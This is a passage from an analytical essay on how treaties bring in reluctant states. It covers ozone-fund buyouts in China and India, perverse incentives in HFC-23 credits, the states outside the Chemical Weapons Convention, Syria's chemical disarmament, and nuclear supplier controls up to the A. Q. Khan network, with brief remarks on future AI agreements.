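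Donors were late in paying some of the money they had pledged. The Multilateral Fund's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) shows that $124 million of the $983 million pledged for 1991–98, about an eighth, was still unpaid in November 1999. Spending was slow too. By the end of 1998 the Fund's implementing agencies had paid out $434 million, less than half of what the Fund had approved by November 1999.

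Paying holdouts can encourage other countries to hold out. The Fund reduced this risk by paying under a general rule, so a developing country that had joined early could claim the same kinds of costs as one that had bargained. India and China secured a larger fund for everyone, and they received priority only because their industries were large.

The sums have grown a great deal since then. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that governments pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025. The Fund approved $4.49 billion of that for projects and paid out $3.90 billion. The pledges average about $150 million a year, a small amount for a programme covering 144 countries.

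It is less clear that donors will keep this up. The Fund now also pays for cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which members added to the treaty in Kigali in 2016. HFCs replaced many of the older chemicals and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Before the talks, the Ozone Secretariat reported that the treaty's expert panel put the need for 2027–29 at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. In November 2026 governments settled on $695 million, of which the Ozone Secretariat says only $360 million is new money and the rest is carried over. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the previous three-year total at a record $965 million. Since the Fund had so much unspent, the lower figure may partly reflect slow projects as well as reluctant donors. Either way, a country deciding today whether to rely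 on the Fund would notice the drop.

### Paying factories to close

One of the World Bank's first three ozone projects in China, all approved between 1993 and 1995, paid individual companies to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. This was slow and expensive, and it gave the government no control over the national total. It also allowed leakage within the country, because one company could take the money and stop while another expanded to serve its customers.

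From 1997 the Bank and the Chinese government worked through whole industries instead. Firms bid each year for contracts to phase out the chemicals, and those that asked for the least money per kilogram won. The auction helped because factory owners know better than any buyer what it costs to stop, and they have every reason to exaggerate. Firms were paid after they did the work, and inspectors certified that they had dismantled their old equipment.

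In 1999 the Fund paid to close entire national CFC industries. In 2013 it reached a similar agreement over China's production of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the milder substitutes for CFCs.

| Agreement | Sum | Schedule | What the country must close |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, March 1999 | $150 million | Payments over 10 years | All CFC production capacity |
| India, November 1999 | $82 million | Payments over 10 years | All CFC production and eventually HCFC capacity |
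| China, April 2013 | Up to $385 million | Closure by 2030 | All industrial HCFC production, including idle capacity |

The first approvals for the two CFC agreements released only about 15 per cent of each total, so both countries still had to earn most of their money. The Financial Express' *Four firms embark on $82m project to phase out ODS* (1999) reported that India's grant went to four producers. The grant compensated them for losses from staying under yearly production limits, according to *CFC phase out* (2000) in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. The World Bank's information document for the project, *India* (2001), covers production quotas, a verification process and an independent audit.

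China met the 1999 freeze and closed its last six CFC plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years early. By the end of the programme in 2013, the World Bank credited it with eliminating more than 100,000 tonnes of production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The Bank ran the programme and is judging its own work, but outsiders could check whether particular plants closed on a particular day. It is harder to know how much China would have closed anyway. Its refrigerator makers had already lost foreign customers, so some firms had a commercial reason to move away from CFCs, but the chemical plants did not. The Bank lists the growing profitability of making these chemicals among the obstacles in 1997, along with alternatives that could not compete because of safety concerns or limited availability.

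The 2013 agreement went further than the earlier ones. According to IISD (2013), a research institute that follows environmental talks, China must retire idle plants, and funded plants may not switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty doesn't control. Without that condition, a factory could take the money and keep making the same gas to sell as a raw material. The World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014) describes a first grant of $95 million for cutting production, paid in stages as each year's cuts were verified.

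An idle plant does harm only if someone restarts it, and buying it out prevents that. But owners who expect to be paid for idle capacity have a reason to build it. The Fund's rules on incremental costs allow for cut-off dates, so it can refuse to pay for capacity built after them. A cut-off works only if it falls before owners start building to collect the payment.

### What replaced CFCs

Paying the industry to give up CFCs was affordable because customers wanted cold food, clean circuit boards and soft foam, and did not care whether CFCs were used to provide them. In the mid-1980s American manufacturers insisted that they had no acceptable alternative. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and the United States had more than $128 billion worth of equipment that relied on them.

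In October 1986 DuPont weakened that argument by promising substitutes within five years, given "appropriate incentives". A company that built a plant for a more expensive refrigerant would lose money if its rivals could keep selling CFCs, whereas regulation would give it a market. So the substitutes arrived partly because producers expected a treaty.

DuPont forecast in 1989 that conservation and methods that needed no similar gas would replace a large share of CFCs. They replaced even more than the company expected, and its own family of substitute gases replaced less. Electronics firms, for example, found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to skip the cleaning. The OECD cites case studies in which many American industries gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than anyone had predicted. Even the largest producer of a dangerous product may misjudge how easily its customers can manage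 without it.

Factories in Guangdong did not automatically get access to a substitute that existed in Delaware. Developing countries had asked for technology on "preferential and non-commercial terms", but rich members promised only "fair and most favourable conditions". The Fund made up part of the difference by paying for patents, designs and royalties. Technical assistance from Japan also helped industries in Thailand finish a year ahead of their national schedule, according to Nanyangwe-Moyo and colleagues.

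Some of the substitutes have also needed replacing. Many firms moved from CFCs to HCFCs and then to HFCs, and the treaty now limits all three. Under rules published by the Ozone Secretariat, firms that already converted to HFCs may receive money to convert again. This is fair to firms that followed the treaty, but donors can pay more than once to clean up the same factory.

### When payment rewards bad conduct

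The worst case came from the Clean Development Mechanism, a climate scheme outside the Fund. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the scheme let rich countries meet part of their emission targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in another greenhouse gas. Some of the cheapest credits came from HFC-23, a waste gas that forms when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22.

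HFC-23 warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and burning it costs little. Suppose a plant produces 3 tonnes of it as waste for every 100 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22. Destroying those 3 tonnes earns at least 30,000 credits. At an assumed price of $10 a credit, the plant receives $300,000, or $3,000 per tonne of refrigerant, which could easily be more than the refrigerant sold for. The plant could then earn more by making unneeded refrigerant, or by running its process carelessly so that more HFC-23 formed.

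The scheme's board anticipated some of this, so it limited credits to plants that were already operating and capped the rate of waste gas for which they could claim. The first limit removed the reason to build new plants for the credits, but a plant below the cap could still gain by letting its waste rise. In 2010 critics pointed out that some plants had produced less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for it. This is circumstantial evidence that plants raised their waste to earn credits, since the waste rate also varies with ordinary operating conditions, but managers control many of those conditions. The European Union barred these credits from its carbon market starting in 2013.

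The Fund paid CFC factories once to close for good, whereas the credit scheme paid factories for every tonne of waste gas they destroyed, for as long as they kept producing it. Ordering the factories to burn the gas, and giving them grants for incinerators, would have cost far less and given nobody a reason to make more.

HFC-23 is still a problem. Inside Climate News (2021) reported that experts in China and the United States expected the Chinese plants to be hard to monitor even in the best circumstances. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed a continuing gap between the emissions countries report and those scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. They asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share data voluntarily. The gap does not show which plants are responsible, or whether anyone is venting gas they claim to destroy.

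Baselines can create a similar incentive without any payment. For CFCs, the treaty measured rich countries' cuts against 1986, the year before they signed, so nobody could raise the figure afterwards. For HCFCs in developing countries, members first agreed, some twenty years ahead, to a freeze in 2016 at the 2015 level. A country that made an extra 100 tonnes in 2015 could then have made 100 tonnes more in every year of the freeze. In 2007 the members changed the baseline to the average of 2009 and 2010, which left less time to build up production but did not remove the incentive.

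The same question has come up with HFCs. For a group of mostly hot countries, including India and the Gulf states, the baseline depends partly on consumption from 2024 to 2026. The United Arab Emirates reported consumption for 2024 equivalent to 149 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, over 20 per cent more than India and Brazil combined, according to the environmental campaign group EIA (2026). EIA does not claim that the country inflated its consumption to raise its baseline. The treaty counts imports as consumption even if they are still in a warehouse, so traders stockpiling ahead of expected restrictions could produce such a figure without any government plan. India has the same baseline years and reported far less, which suggests that the incentive alone does not explain the Emirates' figure.

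### When a buyout can work

The CFC buyouts depended on countries outside the treaty wanting the product but not the harm it caused. India could give up CFCs and keep its refrigerators. A government that wants a nuclear weapon to frighten a neighbour wants the danger that the treaty is meant to remove, so no harmless substitute will satisfy it. The same distinction will affect offers to share the benefits of AI, since a government may want the medical research, the military advantage or both.

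The buyer must also be able to verify the closure. India had four CFC producers, and auditors could check their output against a quota. China had more plants, but they were industrial sites where inspectors could watch workers dismantle the equipment. But confirming that a known factory has closed does not show that nobody has opened another. Small Chinese workshops were found making CFC-11 after the official industry had closed, so a buyout also requires continued monitoring of places that never applied for the money.

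## States outside the Chemical Weapons Convention

The ozone treaty's first trade bans were already in force when negotiators finished the CWC in 1992. The CWC also restricts trade with non-members, but its rules cover much less trade than the ozone treaty's, and Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have still not joined.

### What members may sell to outsiders

The convention's schedules determine both how closely inspectors monitor a chemical and whether a member may sell it to a state outside the treaty. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide by OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar, sets out the rules.

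| List | Examples | Trade between members | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Only for research, medicine, drug-making or protection, with 30 days' notice | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | Allowed; governments report yearly totals | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) | Allowed; governments report yearly totals | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate |

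The ban on Schedule 1 chemicals has almost no effect on a non-member's ordinary trade, because these chemicals have hardly any peaceful use. Even a member may hold no more than a tonne of them in total.

The Schedule 2 ban affects real industries, since members may neither sell these chemicals to states outside the treaty nor buy from them. It took effect three years after the treaty did, which gave governments time to join before their firms lost suppliers or customers. Members later exempted consumer goods packed for retail sale and products that contain only a little of a Schedule 2 chemical.

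For Schedule 3 chemicals, the exporting country must get a certificate from the importing country's government. In it, that government states the type and quantity of the chemical, its end use, and the end user's name and address, and promises that nobody will turn the chemical into a weapon or resell it to another country. The treaty required members to consider stricter measures after five years, but these sales are still legal. The certificate is weak because the government issuing it has refused inspections, so the OPCW cannot visit the factory named in it. Some members add their own checks. American exporters without a certificate need a licence, which officials will generally refuse under the American export rule, eCFR's *§ 742.18 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)*.

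### The American chemical industry in 1997

The trade rules probably had their greatest effect on the United States, which did eventually join. It signed the CWC in 1993, but the Senate put off a vote in 1996, and several senior Republicans opposed the treaty. Enough other countries ratified for the treaty to take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States joined. If it stayed out, American companies would need certificates to buy or sell some chemicals abroad, and from 2000 they would lose all Schedule 2 trade with members.

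The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby, estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in export sales if the United States did not join the treaty. It pressed the Senate to ratify, even though the treaty would bring foreign inspectors into its members' plants. On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed.

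The $600 million figure came from a lobby that was arguing for the treaty, and it was only about 1 per cent of American chemical exports. The companies had other reasons to support the treaty. They had helped to work out its inspection rules and did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. Their support also undercut the argument that the treaty would burden business, since they were the businesses inspectors would visit. Other factors also helped the treaty. Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate of 1996, endorsed it the day before the vote, and the Clinton administration had accepted a long list of conditions. The margin was seven votes, so any of these factors could have been decisive.

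The trade rules could work without hurting the whole American economy, as long as they worried, before a fixed date, an organised industry that could lobby the legislature.

### Did the trade rules bring in other countries?

Rautenbach and Kumar say the trade measures have promoted universal membership, but they offer no figures. A rough check is possible using the yearly totals in a chapter by Keith Wilson, then an OPCW official, in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). The treaty had 67 ratifications at the end of 1996 and 87 when it took effect four months later. Twelve countries joined in 2000, the year the Schedule 2 ban began, compared with eight in 1999 and four in 2001.

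A ban with a deadline would produce that pattern, but the increase in new members was small. Another ten countries joined in 2003 and nine in 2004, when no new trade rule was about to start. They included Palau, Tonga and Timor-Leste, which have hardly any chemical industry to protect. Wilson gives much of the credit to regional workshops and to visits by OPCW staff, who helped governments draft the necessary laws. The OPCW made 17 such visits between 2003 and mid-2005. Nine of the countries visited then joined, and the other eight began preparing to join.

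Two or three of the four states still outside the convention see national security at stake, and for them the loss of some dyeing agents and flame retardants is trivial. In the tipping model, the trade they lose by staying out is so small compared with the security they believe they would lose by joining that no number of members would be enough to bring them in.

### Egypt and Israel

Egypt refused to sign the CWC in 1993 because Israel was outside the NPT. The Arab League had adopted a resolution making the same link, though most of its members had abandoned it by 2005, according to Wilson. Iraq, Lebanon and Syria have joined the CWC since then, and Egypt is now the only League member outside the treaty. Egypt instead proposes ridding the Middle East of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together.

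Egypt's refusal to join the CWC until Israel joins the NPT can be useful to it even if it has no chemical weapons. Egypt joined the NPT in 1981 without getting anything similar from Israel, and staying outside the CWC is one of the few bargaining counters it has left. A sceptic could still call the refusal an excuse for keeping a chemical arsenal. Outside investigators concluded that Egyptian forces used poison gas in Yemen in the 1960s, which Egypt denied. Joining would also oblige Egypt to declare any plant that had made chemical weapons since 1946, under rules that the Arms Control Association summarises.

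Israel signed the CWC in 1993 but has never ratified it, citing security and regional tension, according to Wilson. Its signature has some legal effect, because under the general law of treaties a signatory must not act against a treaty's object and purpose. But Israel makes no declarations to the OPCW and does not have to admit inspectors. Challenge inspections may be especially unwelcome to a government that keeps its main nuclear site closed to outsiders.

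Israeli ratification would not meet Egypt's condition, which is about nuclear weapons, and it doesn't look close. *Oman in joint statement on chemical weapons* (Oman's Foreign Ministry, 2025) reports that 23 countries accused Israel that November of using chemical materials and riot control agents against civilians in Palestine and Lebanon, and called this a clear breach of the CWC. Their statement is not an OPCW finding. The claim of a breach is also legally questionable, since most of the CWC's duties don't bind a state that, like Israel, has signed but not ratified it. Lawyers generally regard the older ban on using chemical weapons in war as customary law, which binds all states.

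### North Korea and South Sudan

North Korea has said very little about the CWC. In late 2003 Sweden asked it to join on behalf of the European Union. According to Wilson, North Korea replied that it supported the treaty's aims but would not join in the current circumstances, and it ignored the OPCW's invitations to events about membership. It also seemed to worry that other states would misuse challenge inspections. Foreign governments have long suspected that it has a large stock of chemical weapons, but for more than twenty years they have given nuclear weapons priority in talks.

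North Korea is already under heavy United Nations sanctions, so a ban on Schedule 2 chemicals hardly adds to the pressure on it, and it has lost little else by staying outside the CWC. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia, and he died. The United States blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. Malaysia was a member of the CWC, but that did not give OPCW inspectors access to North Korea.

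According to The Independent (Uganda)'s *S. Sudan to join Chemical Weapons Convention*, a senior South Sudanese foreign ministry official told the OPCW in December 2017 that the country had "no reason to sit on the fence" and had almost finished joining. Eight years later, the OPCW's head personally invited South Sudan's foreign minister to the annual conference, but the minister was unable to travel. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) expressed hope for a positive answer soon. Visits helped persuade other states to join in the early 2000s but have not yet persuaded South Sudan, perhaps because it has been in or near civil war for most of its existence.

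### Taiwan, which cannot join

Taiwan has a large chemical industry, and its government has said that it abides by the CWC. But the United Nations, which keeps the list of parties, regards Taiwan as part of China, so Taiwan cannot join and OPCW inspectors cannot check its plants.

The CWC has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's exemption for non-members that comply. A Taiwanese textile firm faces the Schedule 2 ban even if it follows the treaty's rules. A member could perhaps argue that Taiwan belongs to China, which is a party, so the ban does not apply. The United States instead treats Taiwan as a destination outside the treaty in its eCFR rule. The rule exempts Taiwan and Israel from a licence requirement for one category of chemical technology, but not for the chemicals themselves.

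An AI agreement that banned trade with outsiders and had no such exemption would have a more serious problem, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### Syria joins, and keeps some of its weapons

Syria joined the CWC under threat of force. On 21 August 2013, during its civil war, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) puts the dead at more than 1,400, though estimates vary. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed with the United States on a plan for President Bashar al-Assad to give up his chemical weapons, and the strikes did not take place. The treaty took effect for Syria on 14 October 2013.

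Assad's government declared 1,308 tonnes of the most dangerous class of chemical weapons. By mid-2014, ships had taken the declared stock out of Syria, and foreign plants, including one at Munster in Germany, destroyed it. No trade ban or payment had emptied an arsenal that quickly, and Syria was at war at the time.

But the declaration was false, and the attacks continued. In April 2017 sarin killed scores of people in Khan Sheikhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force. Members then set up a permanent OPCW team to identify attackers in Syria. By January 2026 it had investigated seven incidents. In its latest report, the team concluded that a military helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. It reached this conclusion on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard of proof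 than a criminal court would use.

Some of the later attacks used chlorine, which is on none of the treaty's three schedules because countries everywhere need it to treat water. Using it as a poison still breaks the treaty, but export rules based on lists could not have kept it from Assad.

In April 2021 France proposed on behalf of 46 countries that OPCW members suspend Syria's rights. According to the Oman Observer, 87 countries voted in favour, 15 against, including Russia, China and Iran, and 34 abstained. Syria lost its vote and its right to stand for office in the organisation. It would regain them once it declared all its weapons and weapons plants, but Assad never met that condition.

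The removal still mattered. None of the later attacks killed nearly as many people as Ghouta, and the government could have done much worse if it had kept all 1,308 tonnes. Fear of American missiles may also explain some of the restraint, since the United States struck Syrian targets after chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. The next day the OPCW wrote to Damascus that Syria's duties under the treaty still applied, whoever governed. The new authorities accepted this and let inspectors in, including the team that identifies attackers, which Assad's government had kept out since the treaty's members created it in 2018.

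The search has been slow. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (March 2026) reported that more than 100 locations might have played a part in the weapons programme, and that inspectors had visited 20 of them. Nineteen of the 26 gaps that inspectors had identified in Syria's declarations since 2014 were still open. Samples from one undeclared site showed signs of nerve agent.

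Inspections in Syria have been difficult even with a willing government. In August 2025, weapons experts from the Assad years told inspectors about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the Syrians to leave them in place, but when inspectors arrived in January 2026, after a delay over security, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that may have come from them. The new government promised to investigate. The cause may have been carelessness, but the inspectors still lost evidence.

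In May 2026 they found a large quantity of undeclared weapons. Syria declared 42 aerial bombs from this find, and in August inspectors verified their destruction, the first in the country since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In early November an OPCW team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the OPCW's Executive Council had meanwhile restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July. The OPCW cited a "change in circumstances", according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026). Syria's declaration was almost certainly incomplete in July, since inspectors were still finding undeclared items in November. The members seem to have rewarded cooperation instead of insisting on the condition they set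 in 2021. That was probably sensible, because the government they had punished no longer existed and its successor had openly said it lacked the money and expertise to finish the work alone.

In October, Syria and the OPCW discussed a roadmap for closing the case, and the Syrian foreign minister said that 18 accused people were in custody awaiting trial, according to ABC Color's *Siria y la OPAQ trabajan en una hoja de ruta* (2026). At the annual conference in late November, the Syrian delegation asked for a timetable for ending the special measures on the country, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. Sabrina Dallafior, who now heads the OPCW, warned that it might have to cut back its work in Syria because members, above all the United States, were paying their dues late, Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security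 Is National Security* reports.

### Does joining mean complying?

Syria is strong evidence against assuming, as campaigns for universal membership do, that a country becomes less dangerous to its neighbours once it joins. Sudan, a long-standing member, may be another example. In 2025 the United States concluded that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024, during the civil war against the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. In September 2026 The New York Times and The Washington Post described a secret programme that had developed and tested bombs and built up a stockpile, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). Sudan says a national committee is looking into the allegations, and the OPCW has not made its own finding.

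The OPCW has not made a finding on Sudan because it cannot open an investigation by itself. Benin, Chad and Mauritania formally asked Sudan for clarification in 2025, and Sudan replied. In March 2026 the OPCW said that it still had no sufficiently substantiated request for anything more. Any member could have demanded a challenge inspection. Wilson noted in 2005 that no member had ever done so, and governments may hesitate to set a precedent that others could use against them.

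Sudan did suffer a small setback in November 2026, when it lost its seat on the Executive Council from 2027. allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that the United States had threatened in March to reconsider Sudan's seat. But African states share the region's seats, so some turnover is normal.

OPCW laboratories found the riot control agent CS in grenade and soil samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line with Russia, but the OPCW has not identified who used it. Using CS as a method of warfare is illegal. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the substance, and the OPCW's one permanent team for naming attackers covers only Syria. Member states would have to agree to create another.

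Many member states could not easily catch a private producer either. In November 2025 the OPCW reported that 62 of the 193 members had only some, or none, of the domestic laws the treaty requires.

Membership still helps a good deal. Members have destroyed every stockpile they declared, including Russia's 40,000 tonnes. Syria's false declaration was also useful because it gave inspectors something to check, and they had listed dozens of gaps and errors long before Assad fell. The new government then inherited a legal duty to open the sites to the OPCW. Egypt and North Korea have no such duty, and a new government in either country would not inherit one.

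### Stigma and low military value

Ramesh Thakur, who edited the 2006 book with Ere Haru, offers a rival explanation in which the treaty matters less. He argues in his introduction that chemical weapons are hard to store, move and spread, that an army needs large amounts of them, and that they have never decided a war. He also thinks they are so disgraceful that, unlike nuclear weapons, they bring a government no prestige. If he is right, most states joined because they did not want chemical weapons anyway, and they would have behaved much the same without a treaty.

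This explanation fits the major powers well. The United States and Russia had modern conventional and nuclear forces, and they gave up weapons that their soldiers disliked handling. It may also explain why Egypt and Israel could stay outside the convention for three decades without starting a regional chemical arms race.

The argument that chemical weapons have little military use fits Syria badly. Thakur himself calls them instruments of political terror, and Assad's forces used them against people sheltering in basements and caves without gas masks. Sarin and chlorine are heavier than air, so they sink into the places where civilians hide from ordinary bombs. A government fighting rebels in its own cities may still want a weapon that is nearly useless against a well-equipped army. If the reports about Sudan are accurate, its generals made a similar calculation.

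The low military value of chemical weapons does not explain why some states remain outside the convention, because a useless weapon should be easy to give up. Egypt may be staying out to get something in return for joining, which depends on how much other states want it to join. North Korea may see a chemical arsenal as a cheap addition to its nuclear one, and it has little reputation left to lose.

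Still, the stigma seems real, since the accused governments deny the charge instead of defending the weapon. Sudan's delegation reaffirmed its commitment to the CWC in The Hague in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention*. But stigma can also lead a government to hide its programme. Assad joined the treaty but hid part of his stock, and inspectors could find the bombs only after a change of government.

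## Nuclear supply controls and pressure on reluctant states

Egypt and North Korea lose too little trade by staying outside the CWC to change a decision about national security. A government that wants nuclear weapons has more to lose, because it needs goods that are hard to find. For decades only a handful of countries sold these goods, and in the 1970s those countries began to agree on conditions that buyers must accept. Such an agreement, in which suppliers hold back the materials or equipment that a forbidden activity needs, is called a supply control.

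### What a bomb programme has to buy

The hardest part of a bomb to make is the explosive material. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a weapon normally needs about 90 per cent. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions. A factory therefore has to separate the two by weight, which differs by little more than 1 per cent. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas very fast in a thin tube, but each machine enriches the gas only slightly. By the standard formula for enrichment, making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one simple bomb, takes about 5,000 early centrifuges running for a year and more than 5 tonnes of natural uranium.

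The alternative is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel. This route requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant, where remote-controlled equipment extracts the plutonium from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

A competent chemical firm can make CFCs from cheap ingredients, so a country that loses its supplier can build its own plant, as South Korea did. But in the 1970s very few firms could build a power reactor or a reprocessing plant, and their customers needed fuel and parts for decades after the sale. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a civilian programme makes secret weapons work easier to detect and gives a government more to lose from sanctions. Such a programme also trains engineers, so a seller that gains leverage from a reactor sale also adds to the buyer's skills.

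Suppliers keep this leverage only if they act together. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that greater competition among sellers makes it easier for a buyer to play them off against each other.

### The first lists

Article III.2 of the NPT, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), allows members to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a non-nuclear state only under IAEA safeguards. The treaty does not define which equipment this covers, so a government could read the phrase narrowly and win contracts for its own firms by asking less of the buyer.

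Fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on a definition, with Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, as chair. One of their aims, according to the Zangger Committee's *History*, was fair commercial competition. In September 1974 they published a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggers a demand for safeguards. According to NTI's *Zangger Committee*, a buyer outside the NPT must promise not to use the goods for an explosive, accept IAEA safeguards, and demand the same terms from anyone to whom it resells them.

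These terms were easier for outsiders than for members. An NPT member had to put all its nuclear material under inspection. A non-party had to accept inspection only of what it bought, so it could run a home-built reactor uninspected alongside an imported one that the IAEA inspected. The early nuclear rules therefore gave countries a reason to stay out of the treaty, whereas Article 4 of the ozone treaty put non-parties at a disadvantage.

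India had already shown how weak promises of peaceful use could be. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States responded by organizing a separate group of suppliers that included France, which had refused to sign the NPT and was not on Zangger's committee. The group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), began meeting in London in 1975 with seven members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada.

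American documents published by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, show that Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, got France to join the group by promising that it would decide by consensus, so nobody could outvote the French. He was in a hurry because West Germany was about to sell nuclear technology to Brazil under loose safeguards. Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, not just the imported ones. France objected that this would impose the terms of a treaty it had rejected, and the United States did not take a side.

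France got its way, and the group's guidelines called only for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Fifteen countries had accepted them by 1977, and the group then held no full meeting until 1991.

### What Iraq bought before 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor that France had sold to Iraq, and Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council found a large weapons programme that the routine visits had missed. Iraqi engineers had been working on centrifuges and on electromagnetic separation, a method that the United States had used in the 1940s and then largely abandoned.

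Much of Iraq's purchasing had broken no supplier's rules. Iraq bought dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and tried to build the listed equipment itself. A machine tool that shapes precision pump parts, for example, can also shape centrifuge parts. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, this approach was a large part of the secret effort.

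The suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991. According to a British record of the meeting, *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95*, they were worried that they had no agreed controls on dual-use exports, so they set up a working group to write some. A year later in Warsaw, 27 countries adopted a dual-use list with 67 categories of goods, by the count in NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) called this the most important export control initiative of recent years.

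The Warsaw meeting also adopted the rule that France had blocked in the 1970s. Suppliers should now sell trigger-list goods to a non-nuclear state only if it has accepted "full-scope" safeguards, which means IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including material it makes later. NPT members endorsed the policy in 1995. Only India has an exemption, which the group granted in 2008.

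The full-scope rule removed the advantage of staying outside the NPT, but it would not have stopped Iraq, which had accepted full-scope safeguards and cheated on them. To deal with NPT members that cheated, the suppliers relied on the dual-use list, and the IAEA added the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report more of its nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places, including some it has not declared. Most states have accepted it, but doing so is voluntary.

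The guidelines are not a treaty. They set out what governments "should" do, and a supplier that ignores them faces no set penalty. The NPT is hardly stronger on this point, since, as Paul observes in *Strengthening the non-proliferation regime*, its text contains no reference to sanctions. Punishment has mostly come from individual governments, above all the United States.

### A. Q. Khan's private supply network

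Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a firm that served Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He went home with centrifuge designs and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant, buying many of the parts in Europe. From the late 1980s he and his contacts sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

A. Q. Khan's network offered Libya a nearly complete centrifuge plant. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, traders in Dubai handled shipping, and engineers in Europe, Turkey and South Africa worked on other pieces. The Malaysian company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not have refused that sale, because Malaysia was not a member. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center describe a related method, in which middlemen buy goods through third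 countries so that the exporting government never learns who the customer is.

Soon after the network was exposed, Braun and Chyba called such trade "second-tier proliferation". Developing countries with some nuclear technology were supplying one another, but the controls depended on agreement among rich exporters, a group that did not include them.

People still disagree about how private Khan's network was. In a televised confession in February 2004, Khan said he had acted alone, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Many outsiders doubt that he could have shipped centrifuges abroad without the army's help. At a Carnegie Endowment event in 2010, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that states are especially worrying suppliers because they have the resources to help a bomb programme and can undermine export controls. If officers protected Khan, better customs checks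 in Pakistan would have achieved little while those officers were in charge.

The United Nations responded in April 2004 with Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw private trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control exports of related goods. The Council used its power to bind all UN members, so these duties also apply to India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. But the resolution created no inspectorate, and it gave governments with few customs officers no extra resources to meet their new duties. In 2003 the United States had also started the Proliferation Security Initiative, which organises willing countries to stop suspicious cargo at sea.

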